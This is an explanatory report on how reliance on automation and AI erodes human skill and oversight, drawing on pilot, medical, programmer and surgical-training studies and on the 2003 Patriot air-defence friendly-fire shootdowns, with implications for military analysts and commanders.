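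On average, the pilots did not get significantly worse on any measure of a mission's outcome, such as how many enemy aircraft they stopped or how many of their own they lost. They improved on some measures of keeping their distance from enemy aircraft. On five of those measures, pilots who returned after three months got worse and those who returned after six got better, which is the opposite of what skill decay would produce.

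Holt and colleagues nevertheless strongly suspect that the pilots had lost some skill and that the study missed it. They point to the small sample, the pilots' long experience, and the practice they got in their normal work. They could not check how much they practiced because few pilots answered the survey about it. Holt and colleagues may be right, but the results also fit the simpler explanation that experienced pilots who keep flying lose little skill in six months.

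The study distinguishes decay that occurs without any practice from "residual" decay, which remains despite the practice people get in their jobs. Most analysts who work with AI face the residual kind, because they still handle intelligence every day. How much skill they keep depends on which tasks they still do. Someone who reviews images that Maven has highlighted gets plenty of practice at recognising vehicles and buildings, but much less at finding them in an unmarked image.

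### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues used simulators to test how well pilots who relied on cockpit automation could fly without it. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft had held up better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand, such as keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next.

This result qualifies Bainbridge's account of the rusty operator, whose clumsy corrections make a process swing back and forth. Pilots' thinking seems to suffer more than their handling of the aircraft. This is worrying for headquarters work, because checking a target takes no manual skill. The slow early losses in Tatel's table are not reassuring either, because they come from skills with a physical component.

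In 2010, a simulator study by Matt Ebbatson and colleagues found that how well airline pilots flew by hand was related to how much flying they had done recently. In a larger simulator study, published by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann in 2016, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, following a set path down to the runway. Recent practice predicted their performance better than either total flying experience or time since flight school.

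If the same is true of analysts, a headquarters cannot use years of service to judge how well they can check AI output. An analyst who searched imagery for a decade but has spent the past two years only reviewing what software flags might do worse without the software than a less experienced colleague who still searches every week.

However, the studies by Ebbatson and by Haslbeck and Hoermann compared different pilots with one another and did not track individual pilots as they came to rely more on automation. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, so practice may not be the whole cause of their skill. Selecting pilots at random makes the sample more representative but doesn't solve this problem. A stronger test would assign some pilots to fly by hand and others to use the autopilot for several months, and then compare the two groups.

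Gan and Gan describe aviation as a profession in which unaided performance has weakened under automation. Their best evidence for a decline over time is a 2013 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. The FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce the skill. Later that year, a working group from government and industry also recommended giving pilots opportunities to fly by hand.

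In 2016, three years after the FAA recommended that pilots practise flying by hand more, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General examined what the agency had done. The FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying without it. It also did not know how often pilots flew by hand and was poorly placed to find out. Manual flying should be far easier to measure than unaided analysis in an intelligence agency, because aviation has standard manoeuvres, simulators and flight recorders.

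### Doctors who worked with AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of several clinics that had introduced such software but still performed some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

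That is a fall of about a fifth. If it reflects a real loss of skill, then in about six of every hundred patients examined without AI, doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found. Looking for adenomas is closer to an imagery analyst's work than flying is, since both involve searching pictures for something small that is usually absent. The study also directly measured how doctors performed without AI, whereas most research on AI at work measures how people perform with the tool or how they feel about it.

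But as Gan and Gan point out, an observational study like this one cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions. Once the clinics had the software, the patients chosen to be examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The clinics may also have become busier, leaving less time for each examination.

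Effort is harder to account for, because the AI might itself reduce it. Doctors who are used to software that marks suspicious spots may search less carefully on days when they don't have it. That would harm patients as much as a loss of skill would, but a reminder could correct it immediately, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover. Similarly, the officer who approves a clinic as a command post may have lost the skill to spot the mistake, or may have checked less carefully.

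Press coverage has made the finding sound more conclusive than it is. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from before and after the software was introduced. They did not take the software away to see what would happen, yet Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* describes doctors who performed worse if the technology "suddenly disappeared".

A more convincing experiment would test experienced doctors, randomly assign them to work with or without AI for several months, and then test them again by having them all examine the same recordings unaided. If the doctors who had used AI missed more adenomas even when told to search as carefully as possible, loss of skill would be the most likely explanation.

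Much of the other research cited on AI and deskilling does not measure skill loss. Communications of the ACM reports a 2025 survey by Microsoft Research and Hank Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, in which knowledge workers said that generative AI made their tasks feel easier. They were leaving more of the problem-solving to the software and spending their effort on collecting and combining its answers. One would expect deskilling to begin this way, but the survey did not test whether anyone had become worse at solving problems.

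Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) discusses several newer studies. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and follow the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. These findings are worrying for anyone who relies on people to check AI, but they concern deference and overconfidence during use and don't show what an experienced person can still do once the tool is gone.

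### When machines improve people's skills

Measuring people only while they use AI can also make its effects look better than they are. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that senior programmers can often work faster and better with AI. That benefits their employers, but the programmers' skills might be growing, shrinking or staying the same. Gan and Gan note that a single test with the tool available cannot show which is happening. They add that some forms of assistance may preserve people's skills or help them learn.

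In the F-16 study, a week in linked simulators helped pilots improve on nearly every measure of mission outcome. The Air Force uses these simulators partly because they give pilots battle-like experience that they seldom get in peacetime flying. The enemy aircraft can also be simulated. In an earlier set of studies, 384 pilots fought more than 3,000 simulated engagements, and the researchers judged the training extremely effective. Because the researchers tested the pilots in simulators much like those used for training, the gains may be somewhat smaller in a real aircraft.

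A machine can give people more practice, as the simulator did for pilots, or less, as an autopilot does. Analysis software could do either. An analyst who marks an image before seeing what the algorithm found gets feedback on every picture, which is more than most analysts have ever had. If the algorithm marks the image first, the analyst never has to search. But letting the analyst go first takes longer, so a force that bought the software to process hundreds of targets a day has a reason to start with the algorithm.

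Feedback helps only if it is accurate. An analyst who learns from an algorithm that regularly mistakes civilian lorries for missile launchers may come to make the same mistake, and so fail to catch it. To avoid this, analysts would need to check some of their answers against what people on the ground later confirmed.

### What is known about intelligence analysts

The most direct evidence on analysts comes from a study that was not about AI, *Assessing Competencies and Proficiency of Army Intelligence Analysts*, by Lytell, Straus and colleagues (2017) at the research organisation RAND. They tested junior and mid-grade analysts in the US Army. Both groups said they had few opportunities to do intelligence work in their jobs and were proficient in only about half of the key analytic tasks. They also scored relatively low on tests of those tasks.

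The mid-grade analysts were better at critical thinking than the junior analysts, but they did better on some job tasks and worse on others. This fits the finding that recent practice mattered more than total experience for airline pilots. It also casts doubt on whether a force can rely for some years on staff who learned their work before automation, because some of them may not have had much practice even then.

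Lytell and colleagues suggest that skill decay could explain the low scores, but the analysts may also not have tried very hard on a test that had no bearing on their careers. Some may never have mastered the tasks. The study compared two groups at one time and has no earlier scores for the same people, so it cannot establish whether their skills declined. It does show that an organisation can deprive its analysts of practice by giving them other work, even when AI is not involved.

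That makes the effect of AI harder to predict. If analysts already spend little time on analysis, software that takes over some of it could leave them with almost none. Software could also take over their routine work and give them more time to analyse. The outcome depends on how managers use the time saved, and those under pressure to produce more reports will probably not set it aside for practice.

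There is even less evidence on planners. The retention studies cover tank gunners, pilots and users of command systems, but include no comparable test of how well experienced planners can find the flaw in a course of action after a year of working from machine-drafted options. Such a test would be easiest to mark if it used flaws that can be checked definitively, such as a shortage of fuel, but planners are least likely to overlook these.

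Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who co-wrote an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on language models, thinks experienced analysts may be at particular risk. Language models tend to produce the most likely answer and an orderly chain of reasoning. Dehghani told Defense One that this could discourage analysts from using the intuitive methods they need to identify rare exceptions. If so, analysts could stop using their judgement well before they lost the ability to use it. Testing this prediction would require following analysts as they start to use the software.

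The Pentagon seems to be in much the same position as the FAA was in 2016. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernisation, has said that people must remain able to critique what AI shows them. But in March 2026 Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to maintain its AI users' skills, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior official who had helped deploy AI in combat settings suggested that, given the urgency of introducing the models, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". As more analysts start using these tools without first taking a test, it becomes harder to establish later what they could once do without them.

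## How do beginners become experts if machines do the junior work?

Routine junior work produces something useful and also trains the person who does it. A new imagery analyst who spends a year marking vehicles in photographs for a headquarters also learns what an ordinary lorry park looks like. If software marks the photographs, the headquarters still gets them, but the analyst misses the training. In experiments, people who hand a new task to AI learn less from it, though those who ask for explanations can learn as much as they would have alone. Nobody seems to have followed analysts or officers for long enough to see whether they still become experts.

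Novices know the least, so AI can greatly improve the work they do with its help. But *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, argues that they may also have the most to lose if AI spares them the effort that would have built their expertise.

### An experiment with programmers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers. None had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

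The AI group scored 50 percent on average and the group without AI scored 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap of about 0.74 standard deviations is large for one that arose in half an hour. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could have been chance. But everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill closest to checking a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. Their screen recordings do show more errors in that group, but the trial was not designed to test this explanation.

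More than half of the trial's participants had been programming for at least seven years, although InfoQ describes them as mostly junior, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. The trial therefore shows how competent people learn something new. An experienced analyst who moves to an unfamiliar region and relies on AI summaries from the first day might have the same problem.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings to see how people used the chatbot, and found six patterns.

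| How participants used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
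| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows learned about as much as those who worked without AI. But these groups are tiny, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the participants chose how to use the chatbot. People who are keen to understand a subject probably ask better questions and score better on quizzes.

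Other trials disagree about the average effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who did badly without AI tended to be those who had asked it to do the work, by writing their text or giving them solutions.

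AI can therefore teach, but a beginner under pressure has a reason to use it in the way that teaches least. Shen and Tamkin told their participants to work as fast as they could, which is how a busy targeting cell works. Telling people to practise without AI may not be enough. In an early pilot, 35 percent of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. These were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning Trio, so trainee officers might be more obedient.

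### Surgeons who mostly watch

An hour-long trial reveals little about training that takes years. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Beane (2020) describes two years of fieldwork on trainee surgeons (residents) at 18 American teaching hospitals. Beane observed at five of them and conducted interviews at the other 13, according to the journal article *Shadow Learning* (2018).

In traditional open surgery, a resident and a senior surgeon operate together. In Beane's example, a resident leads much of a prostate operation under the senior surgeon's guidance, then lets a more junior resident sew the last stitches. Six months later, the first resident assists at a similar operation with a surgical robot. The senior surgeon can do the whole procedure from a console, so she is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get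 "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery.

With the surgical robot, the senior surgeon no longer needs a resident's help, even though the robot makes no decisions and does not replace the resident's skill. Senior surgeons knew that residents needed practice, but also that they would be slower and make more mistakes. An experienced analyst with a good language model faces a similar choice about whether to let a junior colleague help. Beginners can therefore lose practice even if nobody sets out to automate their jobs.

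A few residents became skilled anyway, through what Beane calls "shadow learning". Some moved temporarily to departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot and so supervised them less closely. Others annotated recordings of expert operations or asked experienced operating-room technicians for help. Beane does not recommend copying all of this, because it can cause waste and even harm. In the military, a lieutenant who chose to practise on real targets under the least competent supervisor would endanger civilians.

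Beane also reports research by Callen Anthony of New York University on an investment bank, whose work is closer to intelligence analysis. Junior analysts increasingly pulled reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who worked out what a company was worth. This saved the partners time and kept beginners away from work where mistakes would be costly. In one group, the juniors and seniors ignored the new practice and did the analysis together. They were slower and made some mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole valuation process. The group also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

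This example covers only one group in one firm, but it suggests that training and checking can be the same activity. A beginner who has to understand a figure may be the first person in years to ask where it came from.

### Who pays for the training

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* uses a puzzle from the economist Gary Becker to examine when organisations will stop training beginners. A firm that teaches someone general skills may lose that person to a rival, so it has little reason to pay for the teaching. Firms get round this by having juniors do profitable work while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

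Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI raises the level that beginners must reach before they are useful, but it can also make fully trained people more productive. If a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, the career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

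Suppose a novice lawyer produces $100,000 a year and a trained one $300,000. The ratio is 3, and the career path is safe. If better AI raises these figures to $150,000 and $375,000, both lawyers produce more, but the ratio falls to 2.5 and the career path is no longer guaranteed to survive. Seniors then have less knowledge to sell, so training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path altogether. Rayo said in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

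*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how novices learn by working for experts. In Ide's model, people work first as novices and then as experts, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Only the better experts take on novices, and each takes on more than one, so expertise grows by a factor of *n* to the power *θ* with every generation. Here *n* is the number of novices per expert, and *θ* reflects how much more skilled the best experts are than the rest.

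Automating some junior tasks reduces *n*. The best experts take on fewer novices, so the other novices go to weaker experts and learn less. In Ide's example, *n* falls from 1.7 to 1.2 and *θ* is 0.5. Output immediately rises by 68 percent, but growth slows from about 30 percent per generation to about 10 percent. Three generations later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation. This happens even though every novice still has a job and gets hands-on practice.

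The result can reverse if automation saves experts so much supervision time that they run more projects and take on more novices overall. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points against such a reversal. He cites a study in which firms that adopted it cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment held steady. But the evidence is mixed and does not yet show where the displaced juniors went or whom they are learning from.

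*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model without mentors. Workers in the model gain skill through effort and otherwise lose it at a steady rate. Even perfectly reliable AI can lower their productivity in the long run if the loss of skill outweighs the immediate gain.

These models fit armed forces only partly. A lieutenant draws a salary whether or not the work is profitable, and usually owes several years of service, so rivals cannot easily poach trained officers. Commanders can also order their best analysts to take on juniors. A force therefore has less reason than a law firm to stop training people. Ide's point about mentors still applies, because a junior officer assigned to a mediocre section chief learns mediocre habits.

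### Analysts, commanders and their mentors

Junior intelligence analysts learn partly by arguing with senior ones, who read their drafts and ask why they trusted one source over another, or what would have to be true for the assessment to be wrong. Some in the American intelligence community worry that these exchanges will become less common when AI helps write the drafts, and that juniors will be slower to develop sound judgement. They also worry that AI will steer analysts towards the most common interpretation, even though the profession's standards require them to consider dissenting ones.

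This warning is not based on measurement, and the nearest evidence comes from software engineers. Ide cites research at a large American company, where younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. The study compared working together with working apart, so it supports the idea that mentors matter but does not show that AI reduces contact with them.

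A mentor may also find less to correct in a polished draft. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year resident who submitted a "flawless" AI-written medical note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. The paper distinguishes never-skilling from "mis-skilling", in which a beginner acquires a flawed skill that looks like the real one. In one experiment it cites, medical students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy.

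Asking beginners whether they are learning would not reveal much. Tsim and colleagues cite another study of 157 first-year medical students who examined simulated patients, in which between 95 and 98 percent overestimated how well they had done. A mentor will probably learn more about a junior analyst's progress by asking the analyst to explain an assessment aloud than by reading it.

Commanders need what the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what to do. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) accept that this takes some talent, but argue that officers develop it through education, experience and repeated independent judgement. An officer who habitually defers to a machine's recommendation gets less practice at judging independently.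 Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that if everyone uses similar AI models, a force may lose the variety of thinking it needs to notice deception or surprise.

The argument rests mainly on Clausewitz and research into automation bias, not on measurements of whether officers' intuition has declined. In peacetime, few officers get to command in battle. They practise mostly through exercises and staff work, including drafting courses of action, which software is starting to take over. Automating the drafting gives future commanders one less way to practise, though better exercises might make up for some of that loss.

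### Practice in moral judgement

*The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) applies the same reasoning to decisions about the use of force. Soldiers learn to use force with restraint by repeatedly making these decisions, seeing the results and getting advice from people who already do it well. If machines make the decisions, soldiers may lose these abilities or never acquire them. Vallor calls this "moral deskilling".

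Keeping a person in charge does not solve the problem. Vallor imagines software that defends a government network but needs a human supervisor to approve each counterattack, judging whether it is proportionate and aimed at the right party. Vallor argues that to be fit to overrule a decision, a person must have made the same or similar kinds of decisions. If people no longer make them, it is unclear where the supervisor would have learned. Studying law and ethics would not be enough. A supervisor who watches over hundreds of drones, or has a fraction of a second to object, would also get little practice from supervising.

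Requiring supervisors to have done the work themselves is too strict for simple errors. Anyone can see that a target's coordinates lie in the middle of a lake, even if they have never chosen a target. The requirement is more convincing for judgments of proportionality, where the supervisor must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain and no reference book gives the answer.

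Vallor also believes the loss would matter even if machines made better decisions than people. Society regards soldiers as professionals rather than mercenaries or criminals partly because it expects them to exercise moral judgement. Someone could reject this claim about the value of military virtue and still worry about whether supervisors can catch mistakes.

The usual reply is that automation frees people to concentrate on judgement. Vallor concedes that computers have so far improved workers' skills, by taking over tasks such as filing and copying, about as often as they have eroded them. In a later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she allows that technology could improve moral skills too, but holds that market and cultural forces do not currently favour this. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* goes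 further and treats judgement as a finite resource that people can save for the decisions that need it most.

Australian artillery gunners, for example, let a computer work out the firing data but must check it by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire, according to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre. The computer saves time, and the check gives someone regular practice. The article concludes that AI is adding to the skills officers need without replacing the core ones, but warns that depending on it too much could deskill them.

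The argument that automation frees officers for harder thinking works best for those who already have good judgement. A colonel who no longer has to combine reports by hand can use the time to question a plan's assumptions. A lieutenant may not know which assumptions to question, because officers used to learn which ones go wrong by combining reports. Some junior work, such as reformatting slides, teaches very little, so a force would need to know which tasks teach people something before it automates them.

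An organization that automates junior work would also have to use the time it saves for training, and RAND's tests of US Army analysts suggest this won't happen by itself. Simulators could provide some practice. But Vallor doubts that simulations carry enough moral weight to form a person's character, and Beane wants learners to struggle with real work.

Military institutions can erode expertise as well as machines can. Hovd, responding to Vallor in *Tools of war and virtue*, points to the structure of these institutions as a source of ethical deskilling. Vallor likewise accepts that an army could weaken its officers' judgement with rigid templates and decision trees, even without automation.

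### Why a shortage takes years to appear

Armed forces are especially vulnerable to a gap in training because they promote from within. The colonel who runs a division's operations usually joined as a lieutenant many years earlier. Forces bring in some doctors, lawyers and technical specialists at higher ranks, but they can rarely hire an experienced commander from outside, because the only other employers of such commanders are foreign armies. A law firm short of senior lawyers, by contrast, can recruit from a rival. Intelligence agencies have somewhat more choice, though many of the contractors they could hire learned the work in government.

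A shortage of senior analysts can stay hidden for years. Suppose an intelligence corps takes in 100 people a year, 10 percent of those remaining from each intake leave every year, and it takes 12 years to become a senior analyst. About 28 people from each intake (100 × 0.9¹²) will still be there after 12 years.

In 2027 the corps decides that software can do most of the junior work and cuts its intake to 40. It still gets 28 new senior analysts a year until 2039, because everyone who reaches that level before then joined before the cut. During those 12 years the corps saves money, and its experienced staff keep catching the software's mistakes. In 2039 the number of new senior analysts drops to 11 a year.

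If the corps notices this in 2039 and immediately restores its intake to 100, it will still produce only 11 senior analysts a year until 2051. By then it will have produced about 200 fewer than it would have without the cut. Whether 11 a year is enough depends on how much checking ability the corps needs to keep in reserve.

The corps could try to keep more of its people. To get 28 senior analysts from an intake of 40, it would have to reduce annual departures from 10 percent to about 3 percent, which would be difficult if private employers want the same people. Real departures are not spread evenly over the years, because many people leave when their required service ends, and this changes the numbers but not the 12-year delay.

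These figures assume that everyone who stays for 12 years becomes an expert. But a force can recruit as many people as before and still lose the training, as the US Navy did when it closed its course for new ship's officers. Suppose the corps still recruits 100 people a year, but AI does so much of their early work that only 40 percent of those who stay learn to work without it. The corps would still promote 28 people a year to senior analyst, but only about 11 of them would be able to check the software. This shortage would not appear in personnel records, so the corps would have to test its analysts to find it.

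## What happened when the US Army automated Patriot air defence?

In 2003, the US Army discovered that the crews of its Patriot air-defence missiles lacked the expertise needed to oversee them. Patriot can choose targets and fire by itself, and after its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted it more and trained its crews less. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Army investigators severely criticised the training. But poor training was only one of several causes, because the British aircraft's identification equipment had also failed and radar interference had produced a false target.

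### Logic built for nuclear war

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them as aircraft, ballistic missiles or other threats. Three soldiers run the control van: an officer who decides when to fire, an assistant and a communications operator. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and a crew member must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless someone stops it.

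Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the manufacturer's engineers about the automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles.

Safeguard was designed to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a wrong shot mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot covers the lower sky, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly. Once the crew had switched to automatic mode, they could also do little to influence its decisions except stop a launch. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use this mode.

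### After the 1991 war

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which move too fast for people to direct every step of an interception, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results. Critics later argued that Patriot had often missed, a dispute that Hawley leaves aside. There were also reports of near misses involving friendly aircraft.

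In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training, though Hawley provides no figures for either change. By 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to the CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

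*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing given after the 2003 war. According to the briefing, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Most of these officers probably never learned those skills. The officer in the van is usually a lieutenant or a warrant officer, and the Army moves crews on quickly, so few of those on duty in 2003 can have held the same post in 1991. Automation was also not the only cause of the loss, because the Army had changed the kind of target that crews practised against.

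### The British Tornado

Just before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew saw it displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an automatic radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men on board.

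The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the British board of inquiry. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using very broad criteria, based on such missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

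The crew also knew little about what else was flying. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had known more.

The board described the crew as fully trained. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on training them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

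The British board says the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says they had less than ten seconds. An expert with a minute might have asked the neighbouring battery about the track or noticed that it was behaving oddly for a missile, but in ten seconds expertise would have helped mainly by making the crew more willing to hold fire.

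### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Units began keeping their launchers on standby, which let them leave the system in automatic mode, since it would not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know what mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

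The interceptor was a new type that switches on its own radar seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. If the evidence was on the screen, though, a more skilled officer might have acted on it.

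US Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the war. In a third incident, on 25 March, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal (2004).

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

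### What the investigators found

The American boards' full reports are classified, but Hawley quotes parts of them. The Army's board criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. It called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

The Army trained crews to fight an air battle much as it trained them to set up the equipment, by having them repeat a fixed routine until they got it right. It had tests, as the imaginary intelligence corps would need, but they measured how well crews performed the routine rather than how well they could fight an air battle. Crews who passed believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders.

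Earlier trials had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it detected. The manufacturer and the Army did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach the training courses. The crews therefore had to catch a kind of error that their training had not covered.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory also blamed the Army's assignment practices, which often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and moved them on before they became proficient. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) estimated that a new American officer could qualify to run a Patriot van after about eight months, with four months of Patriot training and as little as four months of practice in a unit. An enlisted assistant could qualify in about nine months, and more than half of the assistant's initial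 course covered maintenance.

Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months of training, and American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40. The Israelis also automatically took people off duty if they failed a regular practical exam. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either organisation had found the right length of training, nor do they compare how many mistakes the crews made. The American figures came from conversations with experts rather than personnel records, but differences in how people counted could not easily explain a gap of that size.

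Much of the public evidence about the crews comes from Hawley, who had predicted the problem in 1992 and might therefore see the shootdowns as confirmation. But others reached similar conclusions. The British board independently criticised the crew's training, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley places little of the blame on the crews and most of it on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

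### When approval adds nothing

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automated one. If the software wrongly marks ten friendly aircraft as missiles, a crew in semi-automatic mode who cannot recognise the mistake will approve all ten launches. The result is the same as in automatic mode, only a little slower. The rules may still require "positive human control", but Hawley complains that this can mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls.

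The 2003 shootdowns give this some support. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. According to the British account of the Tornado shootdown, the crew also launched the missile themselves. Switching off the automatic mode would not have been enough for crews like these.

It is hard to tell whether the crews lacked competence or merely deferred to the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been taught to trust the system, could not see the wider air picture and had not learned to spot false alarms, so all the causes of failure that Bainbridge's work helps to separate were present at once. Testing similar crews on the same tracks without the computer's label would have helped to separate these causes, but nobody seems to have done this.

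Better training might also have limits. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, because people are so poor at watching a screen for hours and then taking over in seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the laboratory's study, described the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. If Hawley's doubt is justified, longer courses would reduce mistakes but would not make the crew a dependable safeguard.

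Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode either. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that checks each one may be overwhelmed. The difficulty in 2003 was that Patriot faced only nine such missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same airspace.

### How much was the training to blame?

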